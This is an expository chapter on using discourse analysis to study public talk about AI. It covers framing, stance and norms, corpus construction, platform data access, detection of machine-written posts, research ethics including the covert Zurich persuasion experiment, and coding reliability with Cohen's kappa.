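# Discourse analysis of public talk about AI as a way to study its effects on society

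## What discourse analysis is and what it can claim about AI

Discourse analysis is the systematic study of talk and text. It examines what speakers and writers say, to whom, and what they accomplish by saying it. Linguists, sociologists, psychologists and media scholars all use it. Some read a few dozen texts line by line, others run software over millions, and many combine the two. Those who study artificial intelligence analyse news stories, forum threads and social media posts about chatbots, image generators and similar systems. They hope to learn how people see these systems, which uses people accept, and what effects the systems have on work, friendship or schooling. Large studies of this sort are still fairly few. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) attributes this partly to how recently AI became a subject of wide public attention.

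### The basic terms

*Discourse* means talk and text as a form of social action. A teacher who writes in an online staff forum that handing in a ChatGPT essay is cheating gives an opinion, but also accuses some students, warns others and invites colleagues to take a side. A discourse analyst would study all of these actions, then look at who agrees in the replies, who compares ChatGPT with a pocket calculator, and whether anyone answers that comparison. The collection of texts that a study analyses is its *corpus*. Anthis and colleagues assembled one corpus of 371,312 newspaper articles and another of 1,391,195 tweets, alongside 57 interviews with people who work in AI.

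A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue. In Robert Entman's widely used definition (*Framing*, 1993), to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, and so to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A single text need not do all four. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, used this definition to compare 28 public texts (journalism, opinion pieces, think-tank papers) with 91 research papers. The public writers traced the harms of generative AI to history and institutions, while the researchers mostly traced them no further than the dataset and proposed technical repairs. Both groups wrote about the same subject but framed it differently, since they presented different causes and remedies.

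*Stance* is an author's position towards a named object: favourable, unfavourable or neutral. It is easy to confuse with tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. Similarly, someone who calls ChatGPT's prose dreary but would hate to lose it is negative in tone and favourable to ChatGPT. Stance also depends on the object. "My school was right to ban ChatGPT" is favourable to the ban, unfavourable to ChatGPT in that school, and unclear about AI in medicine.

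A *norm* is a shared expectation about what people ought to do, backed by approval or sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe others follow it and think it ought to be followed. For example, if members of a writing forum label the stories they drafted with a chatbot, the practice is a norm if they do it because they expect the others to label theirs and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't, but only a regularity if each member does it out of private habit.

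### Where the approach comes from

In *The Archaeology of Knowledge* the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1969) described discourses as practices that "systematically form the objects of which they speak". His main example was nineteenth-century psychiatry. Doctors of that period began to speak of the delinquent as a medical case. Foucault argued that new relations among courts, hospitals, police inquiries, families and doctors made this possible, and that it could not be explained just by some psychiatrist noticing a resemblance between crime and madness. He said he was not trying to find out who had really been mad. A study of "AI addiction" using his approach would examine how clinics, newspapers and companies came to speak of such a condition, and would leave open how many people have it. Bacchi and Bonham (2014) caution that Foucault used "discourse" to refer to knowledge, meaning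 what counts as true, and not to language. Counting words in tweets is therefore a rather different kind of study, even when it is also called discourse analysis.

Critical discourse analysis, which came out of linguistics, studies the role of language in power and inequality. Its practitioners openly take a political position. They have no single method, as Teun van Dijk, a leading practitioner, insists in a 2015 definition reproduced by Quality Research International. One common procedure, from the linguist Norman Fairclough, is to describe a text's wording, interpret how its writer produced it and how readers may understand it, and then explain its social causes and effects. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, adapted this procedure to 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He found that the executives' positions moved further apart after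 the launch of ChatGPT, and that writing that treats technology as the superior answer to social problems generally increased.

Critics say the critical school is biased, follows loose procedures and does too little empirical testing. Pérez-Urbina addressed the bias and loose procedures with a published coding scheme (a rulebook for assigning sentences to categories) and numerical scores. Pérez-Urbina deliberately made no claims about how the executives' words affected an audience, because finding that out would take methods other than reading the words.

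In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman used "frame" for the schemas people use, in their thinking and their dealings with one another, to interpret and organise experience. Entman applied the idea to communication and located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. The frames in these four places need not match. For example, a journalist may write about a chatbot as a labour-saving tool, while readers take the article as news of coming layoffs. Coding the article for frames identifies those in the text, but claims about frames in the other three places need separate evidence.

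### Four claims and one forum post

A study of AI talk may claim that people perceive AI in a certain way, that a group holds a norm about its use, that AI has had a certain consequence, or that the talk itself has changed what people think or do. It is easy to slide from one of these to another, since the same quotation can illustrate all four. Take an invented post from a forum for users of companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner:

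> my chatbot got me through the winter and I stopped calling my friends

A researcher who treats this post as evidence that people find chatbots comforting must first assume that the post is sincere and that they have read its tone correctly. The second half could be a boast, a confession or a plea for somebody to object, and the thirteen words don't show which. Even if the poster does find chatbots comforting, concluding that people in general do requires assuming that those who post resemble those who don't.

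That second assumption fails often enough to matter. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) measured the stance of 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its launch. The average stance grew more critical, mainly because people who joined the conversation later were more sceptical, and much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. A researcher who saw only the average would have missed this composition effect and reported that public opinion was souring.

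Researchers studying companion forums also risk treating a moving but uncommon post as typical. Of the Reddit posts on human–AI romance in *Technically Love* (2026), 31% concerned technical problems and 26% concerned platform rules and moderation. Only 17% were about users' own behaviour and its personal consequences, and 6% described an intimate relationship with a chatbot. *Me and My Bot* (2026) begins with the question of how much talk about AI companions describes the poster's own relationship.

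To support a claim about perception, researchers therefore need to ask people who did not volunteer their views. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) combined 595,403 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with 68 interviews and a survey of 934 people. Attention on Weibo moved from work and productivity towards education and emotional interaction, but the posts' evaluation of AI showed no systematic shift once the researchers had adjusted for source and topic. The study treats the posts as a record of public discourse and relies on the survey for individual trust. Surveys are skewed too. This one drew its respondents from an online panel, and they had a mean age of 29 and two in three had a degree. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) compared artists' survey answers with public texts on AI art to see how well public discussion represents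 artists' concerns. The researchers found the texts through Google Search, which favours prominent sources, and left out Reddit and Twitter, where artists are often vocal. A mismatch between survey answers and public texts can therefore come from skew in either one.

Suppose a researcher cites a forum post about replacing friends with a chatbot as evidence that the forum accepts doing so. The post contains no claim about what people ought to do, so the researcher must assume that the poster expected approval, that other members would have objected if they disapproved, and that their silence or upvotes mean consent. Replies help a good deal, especially rebukes, because people who scold someone for breaking a rule show that they think the rule exists.

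Replies are still not enough to show that the expectation is shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Inferring the landlords' beliefs about each other from their own opinions would have given the wrong answer. Similarly, most members of a forum could privately think a chatbot is a fine companion while each supposes the rest would find it sad. Supporting a claim about a norm therefore requires asking people directly what they think others do and approve of, and ideally finding some evidence that behaviour changes when those beliefs change.

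The claim that chatbots make people lose friends is more speculative because it rests on three assumptions. The first is that the poster did stop calling friends, but inferring what people do from what they say is risky, and is known as the attitudinal fallacy. The second is that the chatbot was the cause. The post mentions the chatbot and the lost contact together without saying that one caused the other, and a depressed winter, a house move or a quarrel could explain both. The third is that other users would react in the same way. If the poster is sincere but mistaken about the cause, the post is still good evidence of how one user perceives the chatbot, but bad evidence of what the chatbot did.

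Testing the claim requires a record of behaviour over time and a comparison with people who did not use the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a platform for conversation with invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people, which fits the invented post. But only 439 people returned for the second survey, and the researchers used a statistical correction to account for the dropouts. They also did not assign people to use a chatbot, so those already drifting away from their friends may have relied on it more.

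A randomised trial removes that doubt. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no effect on loneliness or on human relationships. Both results can be right, because being assigned to chat for three weeks differs from choosing to chat all winter, and we can learn little from the trial about the person who wrote the post.

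Researchers can also try to draw causal conclusions from posts alone. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who engaged with companion chatbots to similar users and compared how the two groups' posts changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. The causal conclusion here depends on the comparison group, which a single post doesn't provide.

The last claim is about the post's effect on its readers. Perhaps a lonely person saw it and downloaded the app, or felt less ashamed of already having it. The poster's honesty doesn't matter for this claim, since a made-up story could have the same effect. The researcher has to assume that somebody read the post, took a particular meaning from it, and would have thought or acted differently without it. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" any influence on the audience, because readers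 bring their own ways of sorting information.

Researchers can show that wording influences people by running experiments that vary the words and measure the responses. Entman's example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice of programmes against it. When they said that one programme would save 200 people, 72% of participants chose it; when they said that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% did. Similar experiments have been done on AI. In a 2021 survey experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews, participants who saw AI framed as technological progress gave more support to related policies, and participants who saw it framed as a risk gave less. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026),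 researchers asked people for their views before and after a briefing that described an AI system in either humanlike or plain terms. Such experiments can establish that wording affects people who read what a researcher gives them. It is harder to test whether one post among hundreds affects someone scrolling through a feed.

### Why researchers start from talk

Although posts can't support any of these claims on their own, they have several advantages as data. People write them unprompted, so a researcher's questions don't steer what they say. Most platforms date them, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories of how they felt. They are plentiful enough that Rauchfleisch and colleagues could compare users from 117 countries. They can also cover periods before anyone thought to run a survey or compile official statistics. Lai and colleagues surveyed their respondents in December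 2025, but their Weibo posts go back to January 2023. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, large numbers of users posted on Reddit about grief and betrayal. A questionnaire could have recorded that reaction only if it had already been in the field. In the section *Non-reactive* of *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik grants that people are less likely to change their behaviour for a researcher they don't know is there, but adds that they still manage the impression they make on everyone else. He quotes a respondent in another study who had plenty of problems but said, "I'm just not putting them on Facebook."

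## Collecting the talk: sources, gaps and machine-written posts

A corpus of Facebook posts misses people who keep their problems off Facebook, and careful reading can't fix that. Building a corpus also loses talk in less obvious ways. A researcher studying how schoolteachers talk about pupils using chatbots has to pick a source, decide which of its texts are relevant, set start and end dates, and clean up the results. Each decision drops some teachers from the study, usually without leaving a trace in the finished dataset.

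### Building a corpus step by step

The choice of source matters most. Newspapers carry the views of teachers journalists chose to quote. Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, carries the views of teachers who like writing under a pseudonym, mostly in English. Neither includes staff-room conversations, WhatsApp groups or emails to the head, where teachers probably do most of their complaining. Teachers may also say different things in private. For example, a teacher might tell colleagues that they mark essays with ChatGPT but never say so in public.

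Researchers collect posts from a source either by searching for words or by picking communities. A search for "ChatGPT" and "AI" misses a teacher's post that says "he obviously got the computer to do it". It also misses posts by people who use AI without calling it AI, such as a teacher who runs letters to parents through a translation app, so everyday use is likely to be underrepresented. Adding search terms brings in more of these posts but also more irrelevant ones, so researchers should read a random sample of the posts the search returned and, ideally, some of those it left out.

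Picking communities avoids the problem of wording. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) searched Reddit for the names of chatbots and their makers, kept 20 subreddits, and built a corpus of 668,063 posts for *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*. This method suits their question, which is how people in those forums react to new models, but it wouldn't suit ours because it leaves out posts such as a teacher's complaint about ChatGPT in a teachers' forum.

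The period a corpus covers can distort the results, whether it is short or long. A short period can capture an unusual moment. The first two months after ChatGPT's launch, for example, over-represent people who try new software early. A long period can include changes in the platform. In the summer of 2023 many subreddits restricted posting in protest at Reddit's new charges for data access, so a corpus that covers those months has gaps. Posting also varies with the time of year, and teachers presumably write more about cheating when essays are due. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found regular swings within the year in advice forums, and therefore compared only matching calendar months.

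After collecting posts, researchers commonly filter out those in other languages, those that are very short, and those that no longer exist. Length filters can remove most of the data. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) collected 38 million Reddit comments and kept the 9 million that had at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the software it used is more reliable on long texts. That was reasonable for its purpose, but a study of norms would lose its best evidence, which is one-line rebukes. Losing deleted posts would also harm such a study. Rahimzadeh and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their collected posts because moderators had removed them or authors had deleted them. Removed posts have often broken a rule, and deleted posts include some that their authors came to regret.

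Whether researchers should remove duplicates depends on what they are claiming. If 200 local papers print the same agency story about AI cheating, counting it once measures what journalists wrote, while counting it 200 times comes closer to measuring what readers saw. Researchers should usually remove copies of a promotional post, but those copies are the main evidence in a study of promotion.

### Who posts

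Even a complete copy of a platform represents only the people who write there. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 US adults in 2025, 84% said they used YouTube and 71% Facebook, but only 26% used Reddit and 21% used X (formerly Twitter), which much of the research in this field relies on. Reddit's users also tend to be young. In Pew's 2023 survey, 44% of adults under 30 used it, compared with 3% of those aged 65 or over.

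Most users write very little. Pew found in 2021 that, among American adults on Twitter, the most active quarter wrote 97% of the tweets. If X is still similar, roughly one American adult in twenty writes nearly everything that American adults post there.

Survey researchers adjust for skewed samples by weighting answers, so if young men are over-represented, each young man's answer counts for less. This requires demographic information, which Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) did not have for the members of the companion forum they studied in *My Boyfriend is AI*. They argue that pseudonyms make people more candid than a survey would, which is plausible for a stigmatised subject, but pseudonyms also keep researchers from knowing who is posting.

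### Getting access

Researchers mostly collect posts through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data from another. Until 2023 Twitter let approved academics download up to ten million tweets a month for free. After Elon Musk bought the company, it restricted the API and then sold subscriptions costing thousands of dollars, as Onizuka (2026) recounts in *Vous voulez publier automatiquement un lien sur X ?*. X now also charges by use, at $0.005 for each post read according to Akdogan's *X API Pay Per Use* (2026), a post on the blog of a company that resells X data. At that rate, the 3.8 million tweets in Rauchfleisch and colleagues' study of ChatGPT would cost $19,000. A well-funded group can pay this, but a doctoral student would probably choose a smaller sample or a different platform, and posts on cheaper platforms are then treated as public opinion.

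Reddit's official API limited Pataranutaporn and colleagues to the 1,506 top-ranked posts in the forum they studied. Ranking depends heavily on votes, so a sample like this favours posts the community already likes and posts that somebody has paid to push up. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026), Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day.

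Many researchers use Reddit archives maintained by outsiders. Ibrahim and Zaki used Arctic Shift, the successor to Pushshift. Arctic Shift can supply monthly counts and text for individual communities over many years. These archives have made long-run studies of Reddit possible, but they depend on a few maintainers and on Reddit's tolerance, and they may keep posts that users have since deleted.

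Researchers can also get data through Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks" such as harm to minors or to elections. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of these platforms, sets out the procedure in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Researchers apply to the platform for public posts and to a national regulator for data that isn't public. For the non-public data, they must show, among other things, that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need what they ask for. Researchers don't have to be based in the EU.

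Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises a talk on 16 September in which Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS reported that regulators had not yet approved any applications for access to private data. Access to public data depends on the platform. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaching the Act. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to drop the contract terms that forbid them to scrape it (collect it automatically from web pages). EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, and that X has six months to carry it out. Reddit came under these rules only on 31 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox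 under Digital Services Act*, and has until January 2027 to comply. In early December 2026, a researcher studying either platform therefore still has good reason to budget for the paid API or an archive.

Article 40 may also suit some kinds of discourse analysis better than others. The Act never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms have used this gap to narrow the word to aggregated, anonymised and quantified datasets. Such datasets could be enough for counting how often teachers mention cheating, but studying how a teacher's accusation unfolds over twenty replies requires the text of those replies.

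### Machine-written posts

All of this assumes that people wrote the posts, which researchers have had to check since late 2022. Machine-written posts are especially a problem for studies of AI talk, because companies have a motive to plant praise for their products. Chatbots cite Reddit more than almost any other source. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes Reddit's efforts against machine-written marketing.

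Detectors work in two main ways. Some measure how predictable a text's words are to a language model, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others are classifiers trained on millions of examples of both. Each kind of detector produces a score, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. La Cava and colleagues set theirs at 0.99 out of 1 to avoid mislabelling human writing. Lowering it to 0.95 doubled their estimate of how much text was machine-written.

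For *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect AI-generated text and applied it to 2.4 million texts. The share it flagged on the blogging site Medium rose from 1.8% in January 2022 to 37% in October 2024. On the question-and-answer site Quora, the share rose from 2% to a peak of 39% in August 2023, then fell to about 20%. On Reddit it rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%. La Cava and colleagues also found low rates in most of the 51 subreddits they examined, with monthly peaks of up to 8.5%, and traced the flagged text to about 2% of active users.

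More recent figures come from companies that sell detectors and have an interest in high numbers. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reports on a million items of more than 50 words that volunteers scrolled past between April and July 2026. The detector flagged 4.4% of Reddit items overall, 11.6% of posts that start a thread and about 2% of replies. Sun and colleagues looked only at Reddit comments, which may be one reason their figure was so low. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, used a rival company's browser extension and found about 5% on Reddit and YouTube, 13% on X, 25% on Facebook and 42% on LinkedIn from July to October. Both samples contain only what people who installed an AI detector happened to see, so they reflect those people's tastes and the platforms' recommendation systems. But both rank the platforms similarly, with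 LinkedIn far ahead of Reddit, and that ranking is probably real.

When rates are low, false positives (human texts that the detector flags) can account for most of the result. Suppose a detector flags 2% of the posts in a corpus, and we know that it also flags 1.3% of posts that humans wrote. The flagged posts are a mixture of machine-written posts that the detector caught and human posts that it got wrong, and a little algebra separates them:

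true share = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 2% of posts and wrongly flags 1.3% of human-written ones, the true share of machine-written posts depends on the detector's sensitivity, the proportion of machine-written posts it catches. If it catches all of them, the true share is (2 − 1.3) ÷ (100 − 1.3), or about 0.7%. If it catches only half, the true share is (2 − 1.3) ÷ (50 − 1.3), or about 1.4%. In a corpus of 100,000 posts, the detector would flag 2,000. In both cases humans would have written nearly 1,300 of these, so a researcher who deleted every flagged post to clean the corpus would remove mostly human-written posts.

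The estimate for Reddit is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. At 1.7% instead of 1.3%, the true share would drop to 0.3% even if the detector caught every machine-written text. Sun and colleagues' detector flagged 1.7% of a test set of human-written Reddit texts, but only about 1.3% of Reddit comments from January to November 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The pre-ChatGPT rate is the better baseline, because with the test-set rate the formula would give a negative amount of machine-written text for 2022, which is impossible. On LinkedIn, the correction would only lower the share from 42% to about 41%.

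Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied the same logic to 5.1 million web pages. They estimated the false-positive rate from pages captured before 2022, let it vary with language, type of site and length of text, and carried the uncertainty through to the result. By August 2026, about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection contained text that AI had written or edited. The correction for language was necessary because one of their detectors caught only 15% of machine-written text outside English. Using it uncorrected on a multilingual corpus would make English speakers look like much heavier users of AI than everyone else.

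Detectors also do badly on short, conversational text. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this by having four language models write replies to real Reddit posts. For the three newer models, the main detector scored between 0.55 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other researchers' low estimates of how many Reddit replies are machine-written could therefore be partly due to detectors missing them, though Spero used a different, commercial detector that may do better.

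AI detectors wrongly flag some groups' writing more often than others'. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written. But deleting flagged posts from a forum where many members are autistic would exclude some of the people the researcher wanted to hear from.

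For most studies it seems better to keep posts flagged as machine-written, run the analysis with and without them, and report both results. It also helps to ask what "machine-written" means in each case. If a teacher dictates an angry paragraph and has ChatGPT tidy it up, the post is still evidence of what one teacher thinks, though it is poor evidence of how teachers write. A post that a marketing agency publishes in the name of an invented teacher is not evidence of either.

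### Consent, quotation and covert research

Ethics boards often consider public posts free to use because anybody can read them, but the people who write them often disagree. In *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Fiesler and Proferes, 2018), few of the Twitter users surveyed had known that researchers could use their tweets, and most thought researchers shouldn't do so without consent. Researchers can't realistically ask a million people for consent, so in practice they usually have to work out how to avoid harming them.

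The main danger is that readers can trace a quotation. Anyone who pastes a distinctive sentence into a search engine may find the original post, then the account, and then everything else posted from it, which may mention a home town or an illness. Pataranutaporn and colleagues opened their paper with a member's own announcement of her engagement to a chatbot, and planned to release the dataset in anonymised form. They point out that Reddit usernames are disconnected from real identities. But a single careless post can reveal who is behind a username, and members of this forum already face ridicule.

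Paraphrasing a post makes it harder to trace to its author, provided the researcher has checked that searching for the paraphrase doesn't bring up the original. But discourse analysts base their conclusions on exact wording, and a reader can't check a claim about irony against a rewritten sentence. When the wording is essential, the researcher can ask the author for permission to quote it.

Some researchers collect less data from the most sensitive communities. Ibrahim and Zaki's sample included forums for bereaved people, survivors of abuse and people in crisis. They never requested usernames, and they kept none of the texts after the detector had scored them. They therefore couldn't study which kinds of people had left the forums for a chatbot, as they had wanted to, because that required individual posting histories. Their decision was sensible, because those histories would have made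 it possible to identify vulnerable people.

Posting in a forum for research raises harder questions than reading it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some comments came from invented characters, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Before others were written, a second model guessed the target's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history. The team's draft paper reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

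The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, and none of the members had agreed to take part. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment. When the moderators informed the members in April 2025, many were furious, and Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers replied that the study would have been impossible if people had known about it, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems are. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

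The claim that the Zurich study had no alternative is weak. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of conversations from the same forum, without experimenting on its users. That design can't measure whether the original poster would have changed their mind, as the Zurich study could, but researchers could have recruited volunteers for that. The Zurich experiment also complicates collecting r/changemyview threads from those months. Reddit banned the accounts, but an archive that copied the comments as they appeared may still hold them, with the invented rape survivor listed as an ordinary user.

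## Reading news coverage closely

News articles are much easier to collect than posts, because databases such as Factiva and Lexis hold decades of dated articles and university libraries often pay for access. Yet few studies of public attitudes to AI use them. Of the 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, nearly 60% relied on surveys and 3.2% on news. *Robots vs algorithms*, by Crépel and Cardon, describes the media as the main place where people set out AI's promises and risks, which is a good reason to study news. Reading these articles closely means asking the same questions of every text and recording the answers so that others can check them.

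### One sentence at three levels

Fairclough's procedure, which goes from a text's wording to its production and reception and then to its social setting, is easiest to follow on a single sentence. Fairclough (1995), in *Critical discourse analysis*, calls these levels text, discourse practice and sociocultural practice. Here is an invented sentence from a newspaper's business pages:

> A wave of AI is sweeping through Britain's call centres, and thousands of jobs will be lost by Christmas.

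The analysis of language starts with who does what. In the first clause, the only actor is a wave of AI, with no mention of companies buying software or managers signing anything. The second clause is passive and leaves out whoever will end those jobs. The workers are missing too, since the sentence gives a number of jobs and doesn't mention people. The verb "lose" also softens the description, because people usually lose something by accident.

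The wave metaphor fits this grammar, because a wave has no intentions, nobody can bargain with it, and the sensible response is to get out of the way. A reader who accepts the metaphor might ask where call-centre staff should retrain, rather than whether their employers should dismiss them. Fairclough also stressed what a text takes for granted. This text assumes that the software can do the work, and the word "will" presents somebody's forecast as fact.

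A useful check is to rewrite the sentence: "Three insurers plan to dismiss 4,000 call-centre workers by Christmas and use chatbots instead." This version identifies who made the decision and who will lose their jobs, so a reader could ask the insurers why. The comparison shows that the writer could have worded the sentence differently, but not why they chose the wording they did.

To explain how the sentence came to be written, we need to analyze discourse practice. The reporter may have copied "wave" from a consultancy's press release. The consultancy may also have given a total but refused to name its clients, leaving the reporter with no insurers to name. An analyst can compare the wording with the press release or ask the reporter, but few do. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 studies and singled out a Canadian one as an exception because its researchers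 had also surveyed the journalists. Claims about how readers interpret the sentence need evidence from readers.

The analysis of social practice connects the sentence to things outside it, such as the law on redundancies or business reporters' dependence on companies for information. An analyst might argue that describing layoffs like weather lets employers escape blame. This is plausible, but critical discourse analysis most often goes wrong in arguments of this kind. Christopher Candlin, who edited the series in which Fairclough's book appeared, complained in the book's preface of analysts who make "too large a leap" from a rather superficial look at the wording to society as a whole. To support the argument, an analyst would need to show a pattern, for example that the newspaper omits the employer when the cause is AI but names the owner when a factory closes. If it omits the employer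 in both cases, the omission is a habit of its business reporting in general and is only weak evidence about how it treats AI.

Such patterns are hard to establish through close reading because it covers few texts. Rubini Cini (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, analysed three Portuguese news texts on medical AI: a report of an event, an opinion article and a promotional piece. Three texts are enough for a careful account of how each one presents the technology. But Rubini Cini also concluded that the media's power over discourse is crucial in shaping public perception, which news texts alone can't show.

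Close readers can also disagree about the same newspaper. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes how João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. They found that the papers present AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as unsettled, which they call "open-ended technological inevitability" and which differs from the hype that journalists are commonly accused of. The papers also often compare AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Ranieri, in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, read 104 articles from *Folha* and its rival *O Globo* and judged the coverage superficial, uncritical and lacking in differing opinions. The two accounts don't entirely conflict, since Magalhães also thinks that talk of inevitability served the big technology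 companies. Still, an outsider can't tell whether the researchers read different articles or held similar articles to different standards.

### Making and testing a codebook

Frame analysts try to reduce this problem with a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases so that several people can sort the same texts in the same way. Some researchers take their categories from theory, and others read a sample of texts first and note what keeps coming up.

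Smith and colleagues used both existing categories and their own to code 28 public texts on generative AI and Black communities. They started from Entman's four functions of a frame (problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy). For the problem, they borrowed five kinds of harm from an existing classification, and for the others they wrote categories after a first reading. A text could have both historical bias and present-day systemic bias as causes, but only one moral judgement. Systemic bias was blamed in 25 texts and historical bias in 21, with more than half of the texts blaming both. Thirteen texts called for regulation.

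Their categories for moral judgement were "harmful" and "both harmful and beneficial", but two of the 28 texts, both from the magazine *Black Enterprise*, presented generative AI as purely beneficial. Most codebooks turn out to lack a category sooner or later. The usual remedy is to add it and recheck the texts already coded, in case any belong there.

*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) uses close reading to identify themes in news coverage, then counts how many articles contain them. The sample was 240 UK newspaper articles on generative AI and, for comparison, 248 on big data. Graves-Sandriman read 20 of each closely, recorded 55 themes in the generative AI articles and merged these into 18 groups. Graves-Sandriman then listed words typical of the main themes, searched every article for them, and checked each hit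 by hand, dropping those where the writer negated or questioned the word. A theme counted as a frame if its words appeared in more than 10% of the articles.

By this rule, the UK press most often framed generative AI as revolutionary, with words of that kind in 63.8% of the articles. It also framed the technology as advanced (30.8%), important (27.1%), easy to use (23.3%) and human-like (14.6%). The cut-off is a judgement, as Graves-Sandriman acknowledges, and a 15% cut-off would have excluded the human-like frame. Because one person did all the coding, we can't know how far a second reader would have agreed.

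To find out, researchers have two people code the same texts independently. Counting how often they match is not enough, because people who apply a rare category will match most of the time just by saying "no" to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 articles and mark those that warn of job losses. Coder A marks 10, and Coder B marks the same 10 and 15 others.

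| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A does not | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 85 of the 100 articles, 10 that both marked and 75 that neither did, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each coder marked the same number of articles at random. Both would mark an article with probability 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, and neither would with probability 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675, for a total of 0.70. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, which means the coders achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

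By a common rule of thumb, the score should be at least about 0.8, though about 0.67 is acceptable for tentative conclusions. A score of 0.5 is too low, so the coders return to the codebook. In the table, B marks every article that A marks and some that A doesn't, so B must be using a broader definition, perhaps one that includes articles saying that jobs will change. The coders agree on a rule, write it down with an example, and test it on new articles, because testing it on the old ones would mostly measure how well they remember the discussion.

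Once the score is good enough, coders usually divide the remaining texts between them, ideally overlapping on a few to check whether their judgements drift apart. A small test can also miss rarer categories. Smith and colleagues tested their form on five of the 91 research papers they studied, then gave each of the others to one of four coders. If one paper in ten belongs to a category, there is a 59% chance that five random papers will include no example of it, in which case the coders get no practice in recognising it.

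A high agreement score shows that coders apply the rules alike, but not that the rules capture what the researcher wants to study. Two people could agree perfectly about which articles contain the word "robot" without learning anything about the frames those articles use.

### Metaphors and pictures of the future

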